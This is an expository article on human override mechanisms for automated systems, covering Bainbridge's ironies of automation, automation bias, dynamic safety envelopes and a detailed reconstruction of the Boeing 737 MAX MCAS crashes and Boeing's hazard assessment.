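# Human circuit-breakers and override mechanisms for automated systems: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and other cases

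## What a human circuit-breaker is and the steps it depends on

A hospital infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse has entered. The hospital sets a permitted range of doses and flow rates, and the pump sounds an alarm when it leaves that range. A nurse then has to come to the bed, work out whether the problem is with the pump, the tubing or the patient, and stop the drug or correct the rate. The pump runs untouched for most of the day, but when something goes wrong, the patient's safety depends on how well the nurse carries out these steps.

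A human circuit-breaker is an arrangement in which a person stops or takes over an automated system once the system has passed a set limit. The limit is a value or an event, chosen in advance, that should trigger the stop or takeover. In a handover, control passes from the system to the person. In an override, the person cancels or replaces what the system is doing. Airliners, automated cars, stock exchanges and AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) all depend on some version of this arrangement. So do drug trials, in which a dosing schedule continues until somebody stops it.

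People often call all of these arrangements "human in the loop", but they behave very differently when the person does nothing. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) distinguishes a human in the loop, who executes each action, from a human on the loop, who supervises, and both from full autonomy. A bank clerk who must sign every loan that a program recommends is in the loop, so no loans go out while the clerk is away. A nurse who supervises a machine delivering a drug is on the loop, and the drug keeps flowing if the nurse leaves. With an automatic halt, the system stops itself when it passes a limit. For example, a factory robot cuts its own power when someone opens the gate of its safety cage.

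Approving each action is the strictest of these on paper, but in practice the approver may have nothing to decide. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes people who only tick a box to approve what the computer has already decided, in a system that wasn't built to respect their judgement. Supervision can be valuable. Tan and colleagues describe a real estate company whose price forecasts went wrong during the COVID-19 pandemic and whose automated system still bought over 6,000 houses, at a loss of more than $420 million. A competitor that kept people supervising its purchases came through relatively unscathed. This comparison is weak evidence because the two firms surely differed in other ways, but buying that many houses takes long enough that a supervisor would have had time to notice the problem.

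### The chain

For a supervisor to prevent harm, seven things have to happen in order.

1. Somebody sets a limit. This is easiest where engineers understand the system well and its surroundings stay the same.
2. A sensor or some other measure detects that the system has passed the limit. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing that no form of supervision can do without.
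3. A warning reaches the person. Sounding an alarm is not enough for this, because alarms can mask one another, as Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, point out.
4. The person understands what is wrong.
5. The person decides what to do, which takes authority as well as judgement. A night-shift technician who must telephone a manager before stopping a production line has an alarm and no decision to make.
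6. The person acts. Tan and colleagues note that a slow connection to a remote system can cost time here, and so can the change from watching to doing.
7. The action takes effect. Stopping the pump does nothing about the drug already in the blood.

Other papers give similar lists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval is little more than a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the standing to step in and a way to change the outcome. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements from earlier work: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The seven steps leave out the last two. A supervisor who is exhausted, or who would rather not be the one to halt production, can make the circuit-breaker fail even when every sensor and alarm works.

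A human circuit-breaker needs all seven steps to work, so if each works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole process works about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). As a similar rough measure for cases where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the share of risks that the supervision covers by the share of failures it detects and the share of detected failures it corrects.

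A human circuit-breaker can also fail long after the system has been designed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take the wheel when rain blinds its sensors. If the same car, unchanged, is later used to carry children to school, it no longer has a human circuit-breaker because no one in it can drive.

### Time needed and time available

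Time needed is the time a person takes to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time the action takes to work. Time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. The arrangement can work only if

time needed < time available.

Manheim and Homewood write that supervision fails when harm arrives before a person can understand what is happening and react. This is hard to check because the time needed varies with the person, the alarm and the fault. A test on rested volunteers who know that a fault is coming will underestimate that time.

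In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) matched the response to the speed of the failure. An operator can shut a process down by hand if it can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs; if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures between these speeds, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. If the response takes more separate actions than the time allows, the machine has to perform some of them.

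Designers can also give people more time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) raises the possibility of reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions until people can keep up. Where one exists, a safe state helps more. This is a condition people can leave the system in without causing harm, such as a parked car or a closed market. A system that can reach a safe state quickly by itself depends much less on its supervisor, and Bainbridge's advice for such cases was to make the shutdown automatic. An aircraft in the air has no such state, because somebody or something has to keep flying it.

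Automation can also shorten the time available without anyone noticing. If a valve slowly fails, a temperature controller can compensate by making larger and larger corrections, so the displayed temperature stays normal. Bainbridge called this camouflage and warned that the trend may not show until it is beyond control. She recommended having the machine monitor for unusual corrections as well as unusual results, and designing automatic systems to fail obviously.

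### False alarms and common causes

A false alarm is a stop, a handover or a warning that occurs when nothing is wrong. When bad decisions are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, one of which is bad, and a detector catches 99% of bad decisions but wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Each day, it would correctly flag 0.99 bad decisions on average and wrongly flag about 100 good ones (9,999 × 0.01). The supervisor would therefore get about 100 false alarms for each real one.

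If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a reviewer would spend more than eight hours checking alarms to find one bad decision. To produce only one false alarm for each real one, the detector would have to flag no more than one good decision in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement. A less sensitive setting would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more bad decisions.

After a month of this, a supervisor who hears the alarm and assumes that nothing is wrong will be right about 99 times in 100, so it seems harsh to call the assumption careless. Jalaeian and colleagues give an example from a hospital, where a marathon runner's resting heart rate can be below the monitor's threshold, so the alarm sounds constantly for a patient in excellent health. They also rank the ways a machine can intrude on a person's work, from displaying a value, through highlighting it and interrupting the person,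 to forcing a hard stop and finally taking control. A false alarm that only changes the display takes a glance to dismiss, but one that triggers a hard stop or a takeover halts the work or puts the machine in charge because of an error.

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 hours and people miss one failure in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncorrected failure in a million hours, so the person has made the system ten times safer. A designer may be tempted to put that figure in a safety case without further analysis.

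The multiplication is valid only if people miss one in ten of these particular failures. They may miss more when there is a common cause, meaning one fault that both makes the automated system fail and makes the failure harder for a person to correct. In each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, a broken sensor fed a false reading to the controls and also set off a string of misleading warnings. If the common cause makes people miss half the failures instead of a tenth, the rate rises to one uncorrected failure in 200,000 hours, five times the expected rate. A fleet that runs three million hours a year would then have fifteen uncorrected failures a year instead of the three the designer expected.

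A common cause can raise the rate at which people miss failures even if it is present only some of the time. If people miss 0.1 of failures without it, as the designer assumed, and 0.5 with it, and it accompanies a quarter of failures, they miss 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2 overall, double the designer's figure. Testing how well operators handle faults one at a time in a quiet room can't establish this overall rate.

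### Bainbridge's argument

So far the person in the chain has been assumed to miss a fixed one in ten failures. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation itself changes the person, mostly for the worse. She began with designers who regard operators as unreliable. Such designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, including handling the worst moments.

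She argues that people take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But manual skills, especially timing, fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. Someone who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become inexperienced again. When they take over, they cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier.

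Knowledge also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and an operator who never runs the plant rarely uses what the training course taught. Operators also build up a picture of the plant's current state as they work. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

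Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, going back to Mackworth in 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also thought that a person could not check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer was there because it decides faster and better than people do.

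She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though simulators can't prepare them for faults that nobody has thought of. She also saw that frequent real alarms keep operators in practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Some of her own evidence complicates the argument. In one set of experiments she reports, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. She objected to arrangements that call on people only when time is short, and ended by granting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed.

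Bainbridge's paper argues from scattered studies and industrial experience, with no measurements of its own, and its first readers worked with control-room panels. Researchers still draw on it. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for persisting ironies in case studies from three fields that rely on complex technology. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to people who supervise AI agents. Bainbridge suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. Mitchell and colleagues worry that newcomers who learn a trade with AI may likewise never acquire the skills needed to supervise it. The evidence they review is recent and uneven, some of it only users' own accounts, and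 they call it emerging.

### Automation bias

Apart from loss of practice, which affects what a person can do, automation bias affects what they are inclined to believe. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, in severe cases even against contradictory evidence. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. An error of omission breaks the chain of steps because the person does not become suspicious when an alarm fails to sound.

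A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which used no AI, showed money missing from local branches and led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran them. The system's users accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them, preferring the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. Prosecutions take months, so the users had time to question the figures. The case shows that having enough time, though necessary for a human circuit-breaker to work, is far from sufficient.

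Mitchell and colleagues report more recent research on experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. The developers fell back on shortcuts, assuming that the agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, the finding that people agree more readily with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. Approvers nearly always see the recommendation first, so they are already inclined to approve it.

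None of this shows how often people wrongly defer to automation in general, since Kahn and colleagues work from case studies, which can only establish that the bias occurs and suggest what contributes to it. In one of their cases, involving a US Navy weapons system, people did harm by trusting the automation too little. Telling supervisors to be more suspicious will produce more needless overrides along with the necessary ones, because the false-alarm calculation applies to suspicious people as much as to detectors.

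### Three designs compared by Manheim

Human supervisors may not belong at that point in the chain at all if they cannot keep up and their abilities decline as they watch. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) examines this problem for machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Such software fails in ways that call for human involvement, but people use it largely because it is fast and cheap, and slowing it to human speed removes most of the reason to use it. The paper compares three ways to resolve this conflict.

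One is a provable safe range, in which the system may take any action within boundaries mathematically proven to exclude the harm. His example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. A car must stay far enough behind the car in front to stop in time even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. In an example with invented figures, both cars travel at 30 metres a second. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops within about 56 metres. The rear car covers 15 metres during a half-second reaction time, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and needs another 75 metres to stop. It must therefore keep at least 34 metres behind. The driving software can be completely opaque, as long as a simple check enforces the gap.

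This approach requires somebody to know the dynamics of the system completely, including the braking power of other people's cars. Manheim defended it in a later essay, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, and explained that the proof assumes the sensors are right and that other drivers and pedestrians follow the rules. Under those assumptions, the proof shows that the car will not cause a crash, but it does not rule out someone else hitting the car.

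A fixed limit takes far less knowledge to set. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by more than a set amount, and choosing that amount requires no theory of why prices move. The halt can prevent a catastrophe that nobody foresaw, but it gives only weak assurance because the limit is not connected to the causes of trouble. Manheim cited momentum ignition, in which trading programs set off a price movement to profit from it, as a harm that continued with the limits in place.

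Manheim proposed a limit that people revise at their own pace, which he called a dynamic safety envelope. Software enforces the limit at machine speed. People, with help from other software, watch for changes in the wider situation and adjust the limit when they find one. For example, a program might ban propaganda accounts and keep learning from the accounts it sees. An attacker could run bots whose messages teach the program to ban accounts the attacker chooses. A statistical test for sudden changes in the bots' behaviour could make the program stop, or set the suspect data aside, until somebody has reviewed the data, however long that takes. Manheim suggested that an industry consortium or a regulator might set the limit instead of the company that runs the program.

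The proposal moves the person from the middle of the chain to the beginning, so the person only has to respond within the time it takes conditions to shift, instead of before the next bad decision. This is a real gain, but it does not make detection easier. An attacker who changes the bots' behaviour slowly enough may never trip the test, and a test sensitive enough to catch slow changes will raise false alarms. The paper does not estimate how often, and it reports no experiment. Manheim wrote that to his knowledge no such system existed, and he called the idea essentially a stop-gap.

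The idea does not seem to have caught on under its own name. Manheim's 2025 paper with Homewood returned to the subject but did not cite the earlier paper. One of its tables includes something close to the idea, a "human above the loop" who supervises through adjustable policy and continuous monitoring. *Safe AI* (2022) also describes safety envelopes that must keep adapting to new conditions, but it has the more autonomous systems maintain their own envelopes, a job that Manheim had wanted people to share. For the human version, Manheim and Homewood list institutional inertia and slow response among the likely failures, which is roughly what one would expect when a committee has to act before a limit can change.

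## How MCAS worked and what the crews did on three flights

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice in its first two years of airline service. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed into farmland south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots were the human circuit-breaker for MCAS. They could counter it with switches under their thumbs or cut the power to the motor it used. The Lion Air aircraft had the same false reading on its previous flight, when a different crew cut the power and landed safely.

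### The controls

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. Up to a point, a larger angle gives more lift. Beyond that point the air no longer follows the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, which swing to line up with the passing air. When the measured angle nears the stalling angle, a motor shakes the pilots' control columns, a warning called the stick shaker.

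The elevators and the horizontal stabilizer, both on the tail, raise and lower the nose. The pilot moves the elevators by pulling or pushing the control column. The stabilizer, the larger surface that carries the elevators, tilts as a whole and sets the aircraft's balance. When it is in the right position for the speed and load, the aircraft is in trim and holds its path without the pilot touching the column. Otherwise, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing. A scale in the cockpit shows the stabilizer's position from 0 units (full nose-down) to about 17 (full nose-up), and each unit is one degree.

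An electric motor tilts the stabilizer. Pilots run the motor with thumb switches on the control wheel, which is called electric trim, and the autopilot and some other automatic functions can run it too. Cables connect the stabilizer to two trim wheels beside the pilots. The wheels spin whenever the motor runs, and a pilot can fold out a handle and turn them by hand. Moving the stabilizer one degree takes about 15 turns, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

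Two cutout switches sit just behind the flap lever. Moving either one to CUTOUT removes power from the stabilizer trim motor, which disables both the automatic trim and the pilots' thumb switches. The pilots can then move the stabilizer only by turning the trim wheel by hand. No setting stops the automatic trim while keeping the thumb switches working.

### What MCAS did

MCAS stands for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings, and Boeing found during early design work that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing responded by changing the aircraft's shape and adding MCAS, which it later extended from medium speeds to low ones. MCAS tilted the stabilizer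 to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder on the control column to keep raising the nose. The force needed increased as the aircraft approached a stall, which helped the pilot recognise one.

MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps (the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) were fully retracted, and the angle of attack exceeded a limit that varied with Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes and two flight control computers, but each computer used only the vane on its own side, and only one computer at a time could command the stabilizer. The left computer was in command when the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. MCAS therefore relied on a single vane during any one flight, even if the other vane gave a different reading.

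The Ethiopian investigators give the rate at which MCAS moved the stabilizer as 0.27 degrees a second. Its first activation on flight 302 lasted nine seconds:

9 s × 0.27°/s ≈ 2.4°

On the flight recorder, the stabilizer moves from 4.6 units to 2.1. This movement of 2.5 units matches the calculation to within the rounding of the seconds. It was about as far as MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation, and the limit was lower at higher Mach numbers. The full scale is 17 units, but flight 302 had only 4.6 units of nose-down travel left when MCAS started. One activation used more than half of it, and another without any correction would have used the rest.

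In the situation Boeing designed it for, MCAS would act once. The nose would come down, the angle of attack would fall, and MCAS would return the stabilizer to roughly its original position. Pilots could interrupt it at any moment with their thumb switches, but using the switches also reset the software. If the measured angle was still above the limit five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS began a new nose-down movement.

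The Ethiopian investigators trace this behaviour to an assumption that pilots who use the trim switches will keep trimming until the aircraft is fully back in trim. Each new activation would then start from the same position and have no more effect than the last, but if a pilot stops halfway, the next one starts with the aircraft already partly out of trim. When a broken vane permanently reads high, the measured angle never drops below the limit, so every press of the switch, however brief, leads to another activation five seconds later.

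Pulling back on the column, the most natural response to a dropping nose, still moved the elevators but did not stop MCAS either. On all 737s, pulling the column while the stabilizer is moving nose-down normally interrupts the motor. Boeing disabled this interruption while MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling. Pilots could still stop the stabilizer with the thumb switches, the cutout switches or a firm grip on the spinning trim wheel. Extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot would also have kept MCAS from acting, but a pilot who had never heard of MCAS had no reason to try them for that purpose.

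### One vane and many warnings

Each vane turns a shaft with two electrical pickups. One sends the angle to a computer that operates the stick shaker and calculates the lowest safe speed. The other sends it to a unit that corrects the airspeed and altitude readings for the angle and passes the angle on to the flight control computer and MCAS. A broken left vane could therefore affect almost everything on the captain's side (the left) at once.

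The equipment rejected an angle-of-attack reading only if the electrical signals were out of range or the angle was beyond the vane's mechanical stops. On flight 302, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second while the right stayed near 15. The left reading passed these checks, even though an airliner climbing away from a runway cannot be anywhere near 74.5 degrees.

On all three flights the stick shaker went off, and the displays showed IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE, which mean that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings do not match. A shaking column suggests an approaching stall, and the two messages suggest bad airspeed data. Neither has anything to do with the stabilizer. MCAS had no warning light of its own because Boeing had rejected the idea, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in *The Design,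 Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The AOA DISAGREE message would have indicated a problem with the vanes. It should appear when the two angles differ by at least ten degrees for ten seconds. Boeing had specified it as standard, but the software it received showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the display, so its pilots never saw the message. The message might not have helped them much, because its checklist at the time listed no action for the crew.

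The most direct sign of MCAS was the trim wheels spinning, but they also spin often in normal flight, when a pilot uses the thumb switches or when an older function called speed trim adjusts the stabilizer during manual flying. On the cockpit recording of flight 302, the trim wheel can be heard several times before MCAS first acted. To notice the fault from the wheels, a pilot had to see that they were turning too far, or the wrong way, while a control column was shaking and two sets of instruments disagreed.

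### The Lion Air flight before the first crash

The NTSB's account of the two Lion Air flights follows *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the preliminary report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT. On the flight before the crash, the left angle-of-attack vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started as the nose came up for take-off and continued for the rest of the flight. The captain's displays showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's.

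Boeing had not told the crew about MCAS. The summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes it as an undisclosed system that relied on a single, faulty sensor. Once the flaps were retracted, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds, and the pilots used the thumb switches to trim the nose back up. This happened several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down.

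The captain moved the cutout switches to CUTOUT. He later put them back to NORMAL, and the trouble returned almost at once, so he cut the trim motor's power again and left it off. This showed that the fault came through the motor and that the crew could control the aircraft without it. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

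They had found the correct override without knowing what they were overriding. They also seem to have used it at a good moment. They had countered each activation before cutting the power, so the stabilizer was probably close to the right position and they needed only small corrections with the trim wheel.

The next crew did not learn how they had succeeded. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude messages and a light indicating a pressure difference in the system that gives the control column its feel. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the stick shaker, the automatic trimming or the cutout switches. According to KNKT's summary, the written defect entry was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault. The faulty vane, which mechanics had recently installed, was still on the aircraft for its next flight.

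### Lion Air 610

The left vane again read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker began during take-off, and the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed as before. These pilots knew no more about MCAS than the previous ones. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed, which suggests that the crew was trying to resolve the disagreeing readings. The crew also reported trouble with the flight controls and the altitude.

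Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds after they finished, MCAS activated again. They countered that too, then had the flaps extended for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered these activations with the thumb switches and never used the cutout switches. They did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

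The thumb switches kept working, which explains better than lack of time why the pilots didn't use the cutout switches. Each time the nose dropped, the pilots could bring it back in a few seconds, and then the trim stopped moving. Pilots practise using the cutout switches for a runaway, in which the stabilizer keeps moving. On this flight, it stopped after ten seconds at most, or sooner if a pilot pressed a thumb switch. Six minutes is long enough to move two switches, and the previous crew had done it after seeing only several activations.

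Bainbridge had warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it. On Lion Air 610, the pilots' corrections had a similar effect. They kept the aircraft flyable, which made the fault look like a series of small disturbances. Correcting also kept the pilots busy, and the aircraft would stay flyable only as long as someone kept correcting in full.

Crews had little margin for a lapse. Two full MCAS activations that nobody countered would move the stabilizer about five degrees, enough to take it from flight 302's starting position to its nose-down stop.

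### Ethiopian 302

By March 2019, pilots had more information because the US Federal Aviation Administration had issued an emergency directive after the Lion Air crash. The directive described the behaviour of MCAS without naming it, warning that a single high angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and leave a crew struggling to control the aircraft. Ethiopian Airlines added the directive's change to its flight manual in November 2018. The captain of the Ethiopian Airlines flight had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and the first officer had a total of 361.

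The following times are in UTC and come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. The position after the second activation is calculated from the published trim rate.

| Time | Event | Stabilizer afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left vane's reading goes wrong just after lift-off and the captain's stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the crew's third attempt | 4.6 |
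| 05:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects itself | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS activates for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates for about 7 seconds | about 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds, interrupting MCAS | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew moves the cutout switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, but the motor has no power | 2.3 |
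| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries the trim wheel by hand | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Electric trim is available again; a pilot trims nose-up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end | |

The Ethiopian Airlines pilots faced more warnings than the Lion Air crews. Besides the stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments, a caution light came on for the left vane's heating. The autopilot's disconnect alarm sounded twice when the autopilot failed to engage. A synthetic voice called "don't sink", and the displays showed an instruction to pull up. Once the airspeed passed 340 knots, an overspeed clacker started and sounded for the rest of the flight. For more than two minutes, the stick shaker warned the captain that he was close to a stall while the clacker warned him that he was going too fast.

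MCAS would have stayed inactive with the autopilot on, but the broken vane also caused the autopilot to disconnect. A computer used the false angle to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the speed on the captain's instruments. The autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed, the aircraft began to descend when it should have been climbing, and after 32 seconds the autopilot disconnected. The flaps finished retracting at about the same time, and MCAS started four seconds later.

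MCAS had moved the stabilizer 2.5 units, and the captain's first correction, two seconds on the switch, recovered only 0.2. The NTSB, using the preliminary report, placed this correction about three seconds after MCAS stopped, while the times in the final report indicate five. The correction led MCAS to activate again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered this second activation by holding the switch for nine seconds, which returned the stabilizer to 2.3 units. That was its position before the second activation, but still 2.3 units below where the autopilot had left it.

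The pilots' trim was also slower than MCAS. The captain needed nine seconds to reverse what MCAS had done in about seven. At that rate, a full nine-second activation would take about twelve seconds to undo.

The first officer then suggested the cutout switches twice, and the captain agreed, 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer. This was quick for a very inexperienced pilot amid several alarms, and the directive probably helped. The crew had detected the fault and used the right switches, so the stabilizer did not move when MCAS sent its next command.

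### Stopped but not undone

The cutout switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer further but didn't undo its earlier movement, so the aircraft remained as far out of trim as it had been at 05:40:38. The switches also disabled electric trim, which could have corrected this easily. The pilots were left with the control column and the manual trim wheel.

The pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds, or about 43 kilograms, for two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. The aircraft climbed from about 1,500 feet above the airfield to 6,200. The override delayed the crash, but it did not bring the aircraft to a state in which either pilot could safely stop pulling.

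To turn the trim wheel, one of the pilots had to let go of the control column. Bringing the stabilizer from 2.3 units back to 4.6 would have taken about 35 turns, though the aircraft was now flying faster and needed somewhat less nose-up trim than that. The cockpit recording has a click that sounds like the wheel's handle folding out, and about five seconds later the first officer said manual trim was not working.

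The wheel was hard to turn because of the load on the stabilizer. A motor normally moves the stabilizer, but a person using the wheel has to move it by hand, through cables and a screw. For the same angles, the load from the passing air grows with the square of the speed. By the first officer's instruments, Flight 302 was flying at 267 knots when MCAS started and between 360 and 375 knots when he tried the wheel, which makes the load 1.8 to 2 times as great.

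Pulling back on the column made the trim wheel harder for the pilots to turn. Pulling raises the elevators, so the air pushes the back of the tail down and the nose lifts. The same force twists the stabilizer towards its nose-down position, against the direction the pilots were trying to turn it. The further out of trim the aircraft is, the harder they must pull, which makes the wheel even harder to turn. A pilot can ease off the column for a moment and turn the wheel while the load is lower, but the nose then drops. A crew already fighting to keep the nose up a few thousand feet above the ground will find that very difficult to accept.

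Flying more slowly would also have helped. The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The false data had made the left and right airspeeds so different that the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which normally sets the power. The autothrottle stayed in a standby mode, and the only sign of this was a display label that did not change. In that mode the pilots could have pulled the thrust levers back themselves, and the runaway-stabilizer procedure tells crews to disconnect the autothrottle. Both pilots mentioned the speed, but they may have had no attention to spare for the levers. Reducing power on a 737 also tends to lower the nose, because the engines hang beneath the wings.

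At 05:43:04, the captain said that the pitch was not enough, and a few seconds later, "put them up". A click like that of the cutout switches followed. The recorder shows two short bursts of nose-up trim, which are possible only with the switches back at NORMAL. The crew also tried to engage the autopilot, but it does not engage when the force on the column is five pounds or more, and they were pulling with many times that force.

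Electric trim was working again, but so was MCAS. Its last activation moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. At about the same time the pilots' pull weakened from 100 pounds to 78, and within three and a half seconds the nose went from just above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it. The recordings ended 23 seconds after MCAS started this movement, with the aircraft more than 40 degrees nose-down at about 500 knots.

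Investigators have disagreed over how to explain these last minutes. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the Ethiopian final report, whose probable-cause statement cites a series of nose-down inputs from MCAS and includes the word "unrecoverable". The NTSB (2023) objected to several findings and had already complained that the report didn't cover human performance enough. France's accident investigation bureau, which read out the recorders, also criticized the report. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the investigation concluded that the pilots' performance contributed even more to the accident sequence than the design did.

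The recordings are hard to reconcile with the claim that the aircraft was unrecoverable. Electric trim had moved the stabilizer when the captain held the switch for nine seconds, and the NTSB reports that the stabilizer moved again during the two short bursts near the end. Ten seconds of continuous trim at that point would have raised the stabilizer by about two degrees, and the crew could then have switched off the electric trim again with the aircraft much closer to balance. But they would have had to work out, while pulling on the control column with all their strength, that a brief press would set off MCAS five seconds later and that they needed a long press before they could safely switch off the trim.

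## How Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots, and what was changed

Early in the MAX programme, Boeing considered the risk that MCAS might push the nose down for no reason. The company judged that pilots would notice and correct the movement within seconds, and that judgement determined how reliable MCAS had to be. The required reliability was low enough for MCAS to depend on a single vane.

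### The hazard rating

A manufacturer seeking US approval for an airliner lists the ways each system can fail and rates each failure by its consequences. A worse rating means that the failure must be rarer and that the manufacturer must do more to contain it, through backup equipment, crew procedures and training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews and accepts the result. Below a lowest rating called minor, which matters little here, engineers customarily work with these limits:

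| Rating | Consequences | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control or backup, or more work for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety, a crew under severe strain, or some serious or fatal injuries | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

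In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, these limits allow ten major failures a year, one hazardous failure every ten years and one catastrophic failure every thousand years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also quotes FAA guidance that no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. If an MCAS failure had been rated catastrophic, the system could not have relied on one angle-of-attack vane.

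The NTSB's review of Boeing's analysis found that Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. The rating describes the danger that remains after the pilots respond. If they correct the trim promptly, they have a heavy control column and some extra work for a few seconds, but if they don't, the aircraft may crash and the same activation belongs in the bottom row of the table.

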